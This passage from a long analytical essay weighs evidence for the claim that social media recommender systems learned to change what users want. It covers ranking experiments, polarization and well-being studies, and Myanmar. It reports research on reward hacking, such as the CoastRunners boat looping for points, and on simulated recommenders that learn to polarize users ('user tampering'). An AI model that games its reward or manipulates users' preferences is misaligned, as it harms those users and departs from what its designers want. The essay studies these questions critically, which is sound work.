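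The accounts people followed help explain why the effect went only one way. Compared with the chronological feed, X's ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organizations and 27% more from political activists. Of the people who switched to it, 11.7% ended up following at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who later turn the ranking off still see posts from the accounts it led them to follow. If the same thing happened on Facebook, Guess and colleagues could have found no effect even though the ranking had influenced people years earlier.

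This study probably provides the best evidence that a commercial feed, running as its owner designed it, changes what people think. But the result rests on about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed over the default, and they may react to ranking differently from everyone else. The effect also seems to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats. Switching feeds in either direction did not affect party identification or affective polarization. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the software promotes whatever political content is engaging, which was conservative in that setting, so it could push people in another direction elsewhere.

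Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the feed themselves in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). They wrote a browser extension that changed the order of posts on X for 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, including support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that showed at least four. For one week, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some users and added extra ones for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

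Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the control groups, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees. Cutting hostile posts by 91% had about as much effect as increasing them by 23%, which may be partly because the added posts all agreed with the user's own politics. The researchers measured these effects the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long they lasted.

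Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts affect people, but they did not measure how many of those posts are in the feed because of X's ranking. They suspect that ranking increases that number, since political posts get more engagement than other posts. But among political posts, hostile ones got no more engagement than moderate ones.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test of five alternative rankings, with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. One ranking favored compassionate or thoughtful posts and demoted insults, and another added posts from credible news outlets. Together the five reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence,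 empathy for the other side or well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so changing the feed on every device might have a larger effect.

Stray and colleagues compare their result with the long-term rise in American affective polarization, about 0.6 degrees a year, and conclude that it undoes about two and a half years of that rise. The comparison helps gauge the size of the effect, but it doesn't mean that feeds caused the rise. The trend goes back four decades, and Facebook launched its News Feed only in 2006 (Reissman, 2024, *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online*).

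A more serious problem is that these experiments change only a few people's feeds. If ranking rewards angry posts, and politicians and journalists respond by writing more of them, people with chronological feeds will read angrier posts too. An experiment that compares them with people who have ranked feeds would miss this harm because it affects both groups. Milli and colleagues and Stray and colleagues both raise this possibility, and it is the best reason to think that the experiments understate the damage.

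Counterfactual assessment studies can partly address this by estimating what a debate would look like under different rules. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) concludes that a chronological feed would make a political debate less segregated as a whole. Users would spread their attention more evenly over the leaders they already follow, instead of concentrating on those popular with similar users. But a less segregated debate isn't necessarily less hostile, and the study does not measure anyone's attitudes.

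### What were people looking for anyway?

YouTube has the worst reputation for leading people step by step toward extreme material. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this idea on a site they built to resemble YouTube. In four experiments, nearly 9,000 people watched real YouTube videos on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage, some with balanced recommendations and others with slanted ones. The slant influenced what people chose to watch but had little effect on their opinions about policy. The viewing sessions were short, though, so the experiments can't rule out that months of slanted recommendations would do more.

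In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to separate the software's influence from the viewer's. Each bot first replayed a real person's viewing history. Some bots then kept copying that person's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations according to a fixed rule. On average, the bots that followed recommendations played videos that were less partisan than those the real people had chosen. The difference was greatest for the people who watched the most partisan material. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video stopped reflecting the old preference after about thirty views.

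Other studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Together, these studies suggest that heavy viewers of partisan videos mostly go looking for them.

However, experiments with bots can't test whether recommendations persuade people, and the study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues covers only the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. Slate Star Codex reported in 2020 that studies had cleared the algorithm then in use, but that some people thought older versions were much worse. Russell's book came out in 2019, so he was writing about the older versions. Outsiders can no longer run experiments on those, so his claim about YouTube may never be properly tested.

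Most people don't see much misinformation either. Reissman describes research at the University of Pennsylvania that found it to be less widespread than journalists and commentators suggest. That could change, since Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025.

### Well-being

Most of the evidence on well-being comes from people who stopped using a platform altogether. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Compared with a control group, these users became slightly happier (by 0.09 SD on an index of well-being) and less polarized on political issues, but knew less about the news. The main comparison involved about 1,700 people.

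A larger experiment, with about 35,000 people, followed in 2020 as part of the Meta collaboration. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) compared people who left a platform for six weeks with people who left for one week. Emotional state improved by 0.06 SD among those who gave up Facebook and 0.04 SD among those who gave up Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 SD would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile.

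Facebook opened to American colleges a few at a time from 2004, so Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, could compare students who already had it with students who did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which they estimate is about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. They suspect that students felt worse because they compared themselves with their classmates.

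Facebook hardly used algorithms to choose what students saw during the period this study covers, though the study is often cited in arguments about algorithms. The News Feed launched in September 2006, after Facebook had already reached the colleges. In 2005, students visited other people's profiles one by one, so any unhappiness the site caused them then did not come from a recommender system.

The experiments that changed only the ranking found little effect on well-being. Gauthier and colleagues found none from switching X's ranking on or off, and Stray and colleagues found none over six months. Piccardi and colleagues asked people how they felt while scrolling. With fewer hostile posts in the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

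The 2020 Meta experiments showed that ranking keeps people on a platform for longer, so it could do harm simply by increasing use. Some of that use is unwanted. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spend on social media. The paper did not estimate how much of this comes from ranking rather than from notifications, habit or friends.

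All of these experiments studied adults or college students, while public concern is mainly about adolescents. The evidence on younger users is mostly observational and conflicting. In *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, though it accepted that some young people are harmed.

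*Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata et al., 2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years. When a child's social media use rose above that child's own average, more symptoms of depression tended to follow a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. Cheng and colleagues (2025) followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in Greater Manchester and found no sign that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression. Both studies relied on children's reports of their own use, and neither recorded what an algorithm had shown them, so neither could establish whether recommender systems played a role.

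### Myanmar

The most serious accusation against any recommender system is that Facebook's helped cause mass killing in Myanmar. In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Soldiers and local allies killed thousands of people and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. Anti-Rohingya posts, some calling for violence, had circulated on Facebook for years.

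The United Nations' 2018 *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate." It noted that for most users in the country Facebook was the internet, and it criticized the company's response as slow and ineffective. The investigators did not determine how far posts had led to violence, and they recommended an independent examination of the question.

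In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International argued that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that Meta had contributed substantially to the atrocities against them. Its most direct evidence about recommendation is an internal Meta document about a video by U Wirathu, a Buddhist monk known for inciting hatred of Muslims. More than 70% of the video's views came from "chaining," in which Facebook suggests a video to someone who has just watched another.

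It is much harder to say what would have happened without the software. Hatred of the Rohingya was older than Facebook. A 1982 law had denied most of them citizenship, and deadly violence broke out in 2012, when very few people in Myanmar were online. People also organized the propaganda deliberately. In 2024, the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar reported that it had traced a network of 43 Facebook pages to the military and found more than 10,000 posts on them that amounted to hate speech. Many people followed such pages by choice, and a chronological feed would have shown them the same posts.

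Facebook also had very few moderators who could read Burmese, which is a failure of staffing, not ranking. Whether the company knew enough to act sooner concerns its choices and doesn't settle what the ranking did.

Facebook as a platform probably made the persecution easier, and its recommendations probably spread some of the propaganda further than it would otherwise have gone. Nobody has been able to estimate how many fewer people would have died with a different ranking, and the number could be zero or very large. Because the harm was so severe, even a small contribution from ranking would matter more than all the effects found in American experiments, which were fractions of a standard deviation.

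### How well each claim stands up

| Claim | Standing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by engagement favors angrier and more partisan posts | Well supported for Twitter | Milli and colleagues compared both feeds for the same users |
| Engagement diverges from what users say they want | Well supported for political posts | For tweets overall, users slightly preferred the ranked feed |
| Ranking makes people spend more time on a platform | Well supported | Use fell when researchers switched ranking off on Facebook and Instagram |
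| Facebook slightly lowers the average adult user's well-being | Fairly well supported | Deactivation helps a little, but ranking's share is unknown |
| A ranked feed can shift opinions on current issues | Supported by one good experiment | Gauthier and colleagues studied one platform in one summer |
| Ranking makes people dislike the other party more | Contested | Chronological feeds made no difference, but targeted reranking did |
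| Social media harms adolescents' mental health in general | Contested | Large studies disagree, and they don't isolate ranking |
| Ranking contributed to the violence in Myanmar | Plausible, of unknown size | Some evidence of amplification, but no comparison without it |
| YouTube radicalizes its typical viewer | Unsupported since 2019, untested before | Bots that followed recommendations saw less partisan videos |
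| Recommender systems revived fascism or endangered the EU and NATO | Unsupported | No study has traced an effect of this size to ranking |

Almost all of Russell's own list belongs in the last row. Besides fascism, the EU and NATO, it includes the dissolution of the social contract that underpins democracies, in the passage that *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes. Some of the experiments studied subjects close enough to these to compare. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed made people more sympathetic to the Kremlin's view of the war in Ukraine by 0.12 SD, which might well worry NATO governments. Stray and colleagues found that friendlier rankings raised people's trust in others by 1.7 points out of 100. Both results point in the direction Russell feared, but the effects are small.

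The total harm could be larger than the experiments measured. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations across tens of millions of users might decide a close election, and if ranking has changed how politicians and journalists write, the experiments would not have detected it. The measured effects are much smaller than the damage Russell described, so anyone who believes the damage was that large has to rely on these possibilities.

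## Did recommender systems learn to change what users want?

Russell's third premise is that feeds learned to change their users because changed users click more. If this is true, recommender systems are a real case of software learning to manipulate people without any engineer intending it. Studies of harm alone can't establish this premise. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed had moved some people's opinions, but they did not show that this effect influenced how the software learned to choose posts.

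A preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by what the system showed them. It can be a side effect. Suppose a site shows a user cooking videos because the user clicks on them, and after a year the user has become a keen cook. The software would have chosen the same videos even if watching them had not changed the user's tastes.

Training a recommender system involves testing many ways of choosing posts and strengthening those that get more clicks. If some of them get more clicks because they change what users want, training strengthens those too, even if nothing in the software represents the user's mind.

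Or the software could plan the shift. It would need a model of how posts change people to predict that a changed user will click more and to identify which posts would cause the change.

Russell's premise requires at least reinforcement. Planning would be more alarming, but his argument doesn't need it, because he claims only that the software found a way to raise clicks that happens to work by affecting the user's mind.

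### A user with two states

An example with invented numbers shows when a recommender gets more clicks by changing what a user wants. A user is either moderate or extreme. A moderate user clicks on a neutral post with probability 0.5 and on an extreme post with probability 0.4. Each extreme post has a 0.2 chance of making a moderate user permanently extreme. An extreme user clicks on extreme posts with probability 0.8.

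A myopic system picks each post only for its immediate reward. It shows the moderate user neutral posts, because their reward is 0.5 and the alternative's is 0.4, and the user stays moderate.

Now take a system that also counts later clicks but discounts them. A click on the next post is worth γ times as much as a click now, a click on the one after that γ² times as much, and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. Showing neutral posts forever is then worth

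N = 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

By the same reasoning, an extreme user who sees only extreme posts is worth E = 0.8 / (1 − γ). Showing extreme posts to a moderate user earns 0.4 of a click now, plus the discounted value of a user who has either changed or stayed the same:

M = 0.4 + γ(0.2E + 0.8M), so M = (0.4 + 0.2γE) / (1 − 0.8γ)

At γ = 0.9, E is 8, M is 1.84 / 0.28 = 6.57, and N is 5. Because M is greater than N, the system does better by accepting fewer clicks for a while to end up with an extreme user. Setting M equal to N shows that this strategy is better whenever γ is above 0.625.

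| γ | Always neutral | Always extreme, if moderates click extreme posts with probability 0.4 | Always extreme, if that probability is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (myopic) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| 0.625 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.73 |
| 0.9 | 5.00 | 6.57 | 7.29 |

In the last column, moderate users click on extreme posts with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, perhaps out of curiosity or outrage. The myopic system now shows extreme posts too, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. Under either system, it takes five posts on average to turn the user extreme. Someone watching the two feeds would see the same posts and the same radicalized users, and couldn't tell whether either system chose the posts because they would change the users.

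Real feeds may well resemble the last column, because the audit of Twitter found that ranking by predicted engagement favors angry and partisan posts. A feed full of such posts is therefore weak evidence that the software learned to change what users want.

Even if we saw a system give up clicks now for more clicks later, we couldn't tell from its choices whether it was planning. A program could reach the 0.9 strategy by calculating M from a model of the user. It could also reach it without a model of the user through simple Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that records how much reward tends to follow each action in each situation.

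### When does training reward a shift?

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams of cause and effect to find out whether a system has an incentive to influence its users. Arrows run from the system's decision, here which posts to show, to the things it affects, and from those to whatever earns the reward, here clicks. If a path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, the system may have an "instrumental control incentive" over those opinions, meaning that influencing them is a way to get clicks. Without such a path, it cannot have this incentive.

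This test defines the incentive through a thought experiment. Suppose a different post could affect clicks only by influencing the user's opinions. The system has an incentive to change those opinions if the expected number of clicks would differ under every optimal way of choosing posts. This definition excludes side effects. If posts change someone's opinions about gardening but those opinions don't affect any click that counts, the system has no incentive to change them.

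The test helps explain why a myopic system behaves differently in the two-state example. An extreme post changes the user's later clicks, but the system is rewarded only for the click on the post itself, so no path to the reward runs through the user's changed opinion. If later clicks are also rewarded, that path exists. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is, and much of the dispute about real feeds is over whether the incentive is strong enough to matter.

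They also suggest removing the incentive to change users' opinions by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. Changing the real user's opinions would then not increase the system's reward. They add that the model must predict what the user would click if earlier posts had not affected them.

That condition is hard to meet. Engineers usually build such a model from records of past clicks, as *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out, and those records already reflect how people respond to recommendations. If people responded differently, the model would change and so would the system's choices, so the incentive can return through the data. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) raise a more practical problem in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep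 getting a feed based on their old interests.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that myopia, which seems to prevent this problem, is harder to guarantee than it looks. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. A system that predicts clicks can score better by improving its predictions or by making its users easier to predict. It can do the latter without changing anyone's mind, for example by driving away the people it predicts badly. A site that shows inflammatory articles may lose its moderate readers, leaving an audience that is more extreme on average even though no individual has changed.

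Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behavior would improve performance, but hidden if the training method would never lead the system to learn that behavior. In a myopic system, the incentive to change users is present but hidden. An apparently harmless change to the training method might reveal it, and the system could then learn to change users.

They tested this with a simple game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

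| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point on the next turn. A myopic program should therefore defect every time, and programs that Krueger and colleagues trained in the ordinary way nearly always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, a common tuning technique that trains many copies of a program at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth, and adjusts their settings at random. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but with large populations the programs often ended up cooperating. A copy that cooperates now has probably cooperated on the previous turn as well, so it is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation when the selection takes place. The selection therefore favored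 programs that sacrifice present reward for future reward, although nobody had asked for that behavior.

Q-learning sometimes failed the test without any such selection. In three of five runs with γ set to zero, the program kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Because it mostly repeated its last action, its training data consisted largely of cooperating after cooperating, which gives a reward of 0, and defecting after defecting, which gives −0.5. It therefore estimated the value of cooperating to be about the same as that of defecting, or higher.

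Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site. Showing an article made simulated readers more interested in its subject, and readers who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and changed the readers' interests faster and further. At low accuracy, it caused less change than ordinary training did. It caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy only above about 60%, which suggests that a recommender must be fairly accurate to benefit from the extra incentive.

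One remedy was to keep moving each program to a different copy of the environment, so that it could not benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

These results may matter for social media because companies also select among versions of their software. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a feed to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. If the company keeps whichever version gets more engagement over several weeks, it may favor one that has changed its users, even though the feed's ranker only predicts the next click. Krueger and colleagues didn't study A/B tests, and it is unknown whether real ones have had this effect. But A/B testing is probably the most plausible way for Russell's premise to be true of a myopic feed.

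### Experiments on simulated users

The clearest demonstrations of learned manipulation come from simulations. Kasirzadeh and Evans had a Q-learning program recommend thirty posts in a row to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for instance, initially clicked left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.1. The researchers assumed that seeing a post from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. They based this assumption on studies of real social media users but greatly simplified the effect.

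With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. This made them more partisan, and for the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no way to polarize the centrist user, so it followed that user's existing tastes. The same strategy worked on simulated users that were not used in training.

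Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering." They say a system can learn it if influencing the user could raise the system's reward. To decide whether a system actually exploits it, they compare the system's policy (its rule for choosing posts) with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two policies would ever choose different posts, the system exploits user tampering.

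This test separates the two versions of the two-state example. Suppose γ is 0.9 and extreme posts cannot change anyone. If moderate users click on extreme posts with probability 0.4, showing those posts forever is worth 4. Neutral posts are worth 5, so the system would switch to them, which means it was exploiting the change in users. If moderate users click on extreme posts with probability 0.6, those posts are worth 6. The system would show them anyway, so it passes the test, even though its users become just as extreme in the real world.

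In the simulation, manipulation earned a similar reward to a crude alternative that recommended its first ten posts at random and then stuck with the source that had done best. This is encouraging, because a company might give up very little by avoiding manipulation. It is also a bit worrying, because training produced manipulation every time even though a comparable reward was available without it.

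Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a basic form of Q-learning because it is proven to eventually find the best policy. The large neural networks that companies use have no such guarantee, so they might never find the policy found in the simulation. The researchers accept that their simulation shows tampering is possible but shows much less about how it would appear on a real platform.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes how a company might detect such shifts before releasing a new system. Their method uses records of past choices to train a model of how users' preferences change, then runs the new recommender on simulated users drawn from that model. To judge whether a change is suspicious, they compare it with what would have happened under random recommendations, a rough substitute for how people would change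 on their own.

They tested the method on a simulated population in which people with certain preferences behave more predictably. They trained one recommender to maximize only its immediate reward and another, using reinforcement learning, to maximize its total reward over many steps.

| | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
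| Value of the same items by users' original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |

Reinforcement learning raised engagement by 31%, but the items users ended up choosing would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The penalty fixed this, but engagement fell slightly below the myopic system's level. The myopic system also moved preferences in the same direction as reinforcement learning, though much less, so making a system myopic doesn't prevent side effects.

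Russell co-wrote this paper, and its simulation is probably among the mathematical models he mentioned to the World Economic Forum. But the paper makes a much weaker claim than he does. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting will be like this. They add that the degree of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured."

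Other assumptions about users can make planning ahead look beneficial. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) simulated people whose sessions last longer when they see better material. Systems that counted later engagement learned to recommend items of much higher quality than a system that counted only immediate engagement. The same kind of training can therefore lead to manipulation or to better recommendations, depending on how people respond. Only data about real people can show which response is more common.

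### What companies have deployed

The evidence about real systems mostly counts against Russell, at least for the period he was writing about. In 2019, the year *Human Compatible* was published, Ie and colleagues at Google and YouTube wrote that recommender systems in practical use mostly predicted a user's immediate response without considering later effects. YouTube's own ranker worked this way. The ranking formula that X has published also scores each post by the user's predicted reactions to it.

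But some systems did optimize for longer-term engagement. For three weeks, Ie and colleagues replaced the ranker's estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of long-term engagement for a small share of YouTube's users. The new estimate covered a user's visits over several days and gave less weight to later visits. These users spent more time engaged per session than the control group did. The researchers didn't test whether anyone's tastes had changed, so the increase may just mean that users were shown better videos.

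*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* describes how Google researchers also used reinforcement learning in a live YouTube recommender that chose among millions of videos. The recommender learned from records of clicks and viewing time.

Facebook's best-documented use of reinforcement learning involves notifications. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) explains that Facebook used to score each possible notification by the user's predicted reactions, much as a feed scores posts. This missed benefits that appeared long after the notification went out. The new system used a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning, to estimate the long-term value of sending a notification and of dropping it, and sent the notification if sending was sufficiently better. The system received a reward when the user interacted with things on Facebook, and a penalty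 for each notification to keep it from sending too many. Facebook retrained it every day on the behavior of the people who had received its notifications.

Gauci and colleagues report that activity and "meaningful interactions" improved significantly. A similar system for people who run Facebook pages learned from several weeks of data and raised daily, weekly and monthly measures of activity.

This system passes the diagram test for an incentive to influence users, because a notification may strengthen someone's habit of checking Facebook, and that habit leads to more of the activity the system is rewarded for. If the system did strengthen such habits, that would be a real case of a reinforced shift, but Facebook did not report whether it had. A habit of opening an app is also very different from a political conviction. The system decided only whether to send a notification, so it couldn't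 choose what political content someone read.

Companies have since experimented with longer horizons, though reinforcement learning still seems uncommon in the largest recommenders. *RecoMind*, by Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues at Pinterest (2025), reports that deployment of reinforcement learning at this scale "remains scarce" and that traditional recommenders still choose one step at a time. In the paper's live test on a video platform, reinforcement learning raised the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%.

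RecoMind counts rewards only until the user leaves, so its training doesn't reward a change whose benefits appear the next week. It also learns from a simulator supplied by the existing one-step model, which keeps its behavior close to the old system's. Ben Ayed and colleagues consider this an advantage. Staying close to the old system makes it harder for training to discover a strange strategy like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where the program spent a quarter of the session showing posts the user disliked.

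Companies have another reason to stay close to what they already do. Researchers who have only records from an old system can often tell which small changes would improve it, but they find it harder to judge a system that behaves very differently. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) makes this point about its own field. It trains a recommender to increase rewards over a whole session, using a public dataset instead of live users.

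A recommender can optimize for delayed effects without reinforcement learning. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest model that predicts whether people will return to the images they saved, on the same day or within a week. Pinterest tested it for two months in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. Clicks on revisited images rose by about 1%, with a larger increase for returns within a week than on the same day. Rewarding a recommender for bringing people back may lead it to favor habit-forming items, whatever the training method.

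Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, built the system with the longest horizon. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes how it estimates the long-term value of a relationship between a viewer and a creator. In 2024 Kuaishou gave the system to 20% of users, more than 20 million people, on the live-streaming feed of its Kwai app, and revenue rose by 38.64%. In a later test on the main short-video feed, average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

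This comes closer to Russell's description than anything YouTube or Facebook has reported, because the company credits the gains to stronger relationships between viewers and creators. If viewers became attached to creators they would otherwise have ignored, the system changed what they wanted and was rewarded for it. But the company set out to build these relationships, while in Russell's story the software learns the strategy on its own. The tests also took place in 2024, so they can't explain the politics of the 2010s.

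All these companies report engagement, retention or revenue, but those figures can't show whether a user's tastes have changed or the recommendations have improved.

### Freitas-Groff's challenge

In 2021 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff asked on an online forum whether anyone had evidence for Russell's claim. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system could learn to change people's preferences, but doubted that existing systems were doing so. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, so any benefit to the software would be indistinguishable from noise, or much smaller than the benefit of showing people what they already like to click.

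He also distinguished changing preferences from supplying information. If YouTube introduces someone to a channel and they go on to watch twenty of its videos, the recommendation has been very successful. But the person may always have liked that kind of video and not known the channel existed.

In the two-state example, whether the system gains by changing the user depends heavily on how fast the user changes. If the chance that one extreme post changes the user is p instead of 0.2, changing the user is the better strategy only if γ exceeds 1 / (1 + 3p). This threshold is 0.625 when p is 0.2, as before, and about 0.997 when p is 1 in 1,000. At 0.997, a click a hundred posts from now must still count for about 74% of a click today. The system loses 0.1 of a click on each extreme post while the user is still moderate, and the change takes 1,000 posts on average, so the average loss is 100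 clicks. An extreme user then brings in an extra 0.3 of a click per post, so the system needs about 333 more posts to recover the loss. A system that counts only the clicks within one session would never use this strategy.

The argument about noise is less convincing. One person's clicks are very noisy, but a large company can average over millions of people. Kuaishou, for example, detected a 0.021% change in retention. A company would still struggle to work out which of the thousands of posts someone saw last month made them different today. It could therefore notice that one version of its feed keeps people coming back without knowing that it does so by changing them.

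One commenter replied to Freitas-Groff that Facebook had used Q-learning for its notifications instead of a simpler method that ignores later steps, so the system was presumably planning at least a little way ahead. This had made the commenter noticeably more worried, though they conceded that Facebook's paper gave too little detail to show whether the simpler method would have done just as well. The example is a good argument against the view that no company optimizes for the long term, but it doesn't show that a feed radicalized anyone.

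Others argued that news organizations change what people want, so an algorithm that steers people toward them must also change what people want. Freitas-Groff replied that this probably takes long exposure. Keeping someone watching for months takes many recommendations, and the clicks on those videos should contribute far more to the algorithm's reward than any later change in the viewer. His critic answered that people do spend a lot of time on YouTube, and that information and preferences are hard to separate. For example, it is hard to say whether people disagree about abortion because they have different information or different preferences. But the critic also accepted that this account differed from Russell's. If a feed sends people to a partisan channel because they will click on it, and the channel then changes them, the change is a side effect of the recommendation.

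The most useful exchange was about what it would mean for software to change people "intentionally." One commenter thought the question was irrelevant, because companies deploy whichever model scores best in training, and all that matters is whether changing users helps it score well. Freitas-Groff agreed to drop the word, but said we can still ask why that model scored best and whether the explanation involves changing what users want. He suggested imagining that extreme political content did not make people more predictable, and asking whether training would then select a model that showed less of it. He guessed that it would select the same model, since extreme content also gets clicks right away.

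This is essentially the test that Kasirzadeh and Evans formalized later that year, and nobody has run it on a real feed. A company can't switch off the effect of its posts on people's minds, but it could approximate the test by randomly giving some users a myopic ranker and others one that counts engagement over months, then moving everyone to the same feed and comparing what they want to see. If users of the long-term ranker had come to want different things, and those things get more clicks, that would be the first direct evidence for Russell's premise. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that experimenting on real users this way would raise its own ethical questions.

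## Were the harms a fault in the software or a choice by the company, and were they corrected?

If a company asks for engagement and its software delivers it, the software has worked as intended. The angry posts that come with it may be good evidence about how social media companies make money but very weak evidence about whether people can get machines to do what they want. Russell's argument is about machines that pursue something their makers didn't want, so a feed that did exactly what its owner wanted would do little to support it.

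A fault in the software can also become a choice by the company. A company may pick a metric in good faith, find out that it does harm, and keep it anyway because changing it would cost money. To tell which it was in a given year, we need to know what the company had learned by then and what it did about it.

### Misalignment as a departure from what designers want

A system is misaligned when it departs from what its designers want, so an aligned system can still do great harm if its designers want something terrible. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, therefore treats whether AI is good for the world as a separate and larger problem.

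Dung says a system has a goal if describing it that way helps people predict or control what it does. He doesn't assume that such a system has a mind.

His simplest example of misalignment is a program that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, rewarding it for the game's score. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI assumed that a program trained to score points would also race. Instead, the program scored more than it could by racing by going in circles in one spot, where it repeatedly crashed into a wall and another boat. His other example is the ChatGPT of early 2023, which confidently made false statements and could be coaxed by users into making racist ones, although OpenAI hadn't trained it to do either.

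Dung gives several reasons to think that these systems did not fail simply from lack of ability, which would not count as misalignment. Steering a boat toward the finish is easier than finding the exact loop that exploits the scoring system. A less capable program might have missed the loop and raced properly, and incompetence is a bad explanation when greater capability makes behavior worse. Language models often give a better answer after a small change in the wording of a request, so they must already have had the knowledge.

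Feeds do well on the first two of these tests. Sorting posts by date is far easier than predicting how people will react to them, and on Twitter the date-sorted feed also contained less anger. So the anger in the ranked feed didn't come from a lack of ability. But these tests can't show that the designers wanted something else. Nobody doubts that OpenAI wanted its boat to race, but people disagree about what Facebook wanted from its feed.

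Dung mentions recommender systems only in a footnote, for much the same reason. He allows that they may be an example, since perhaps their designers meant to show people things that suit them and make them happier, and the software learned to change people's tastes instead, as Russell claims. But he adds that someone could argue the designers' intentions were worse from the start, which would make feeds a doubtful case. This objection would work even if the designers weren't malicious, as long as they wanted advertising revenue and didn't much care how the feed produced it.

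It is also unclear who "the designers" are at a company with tens of thousands of employees. An engineer on the ranking team, a researcher who studies harm and the chief executive may all want different things from the same feed. A reasonable way to decide whose aims count is to look at what the company does when its aims conflict, because someone with authority then has to choose.

### Does misalignment make a product less useful?

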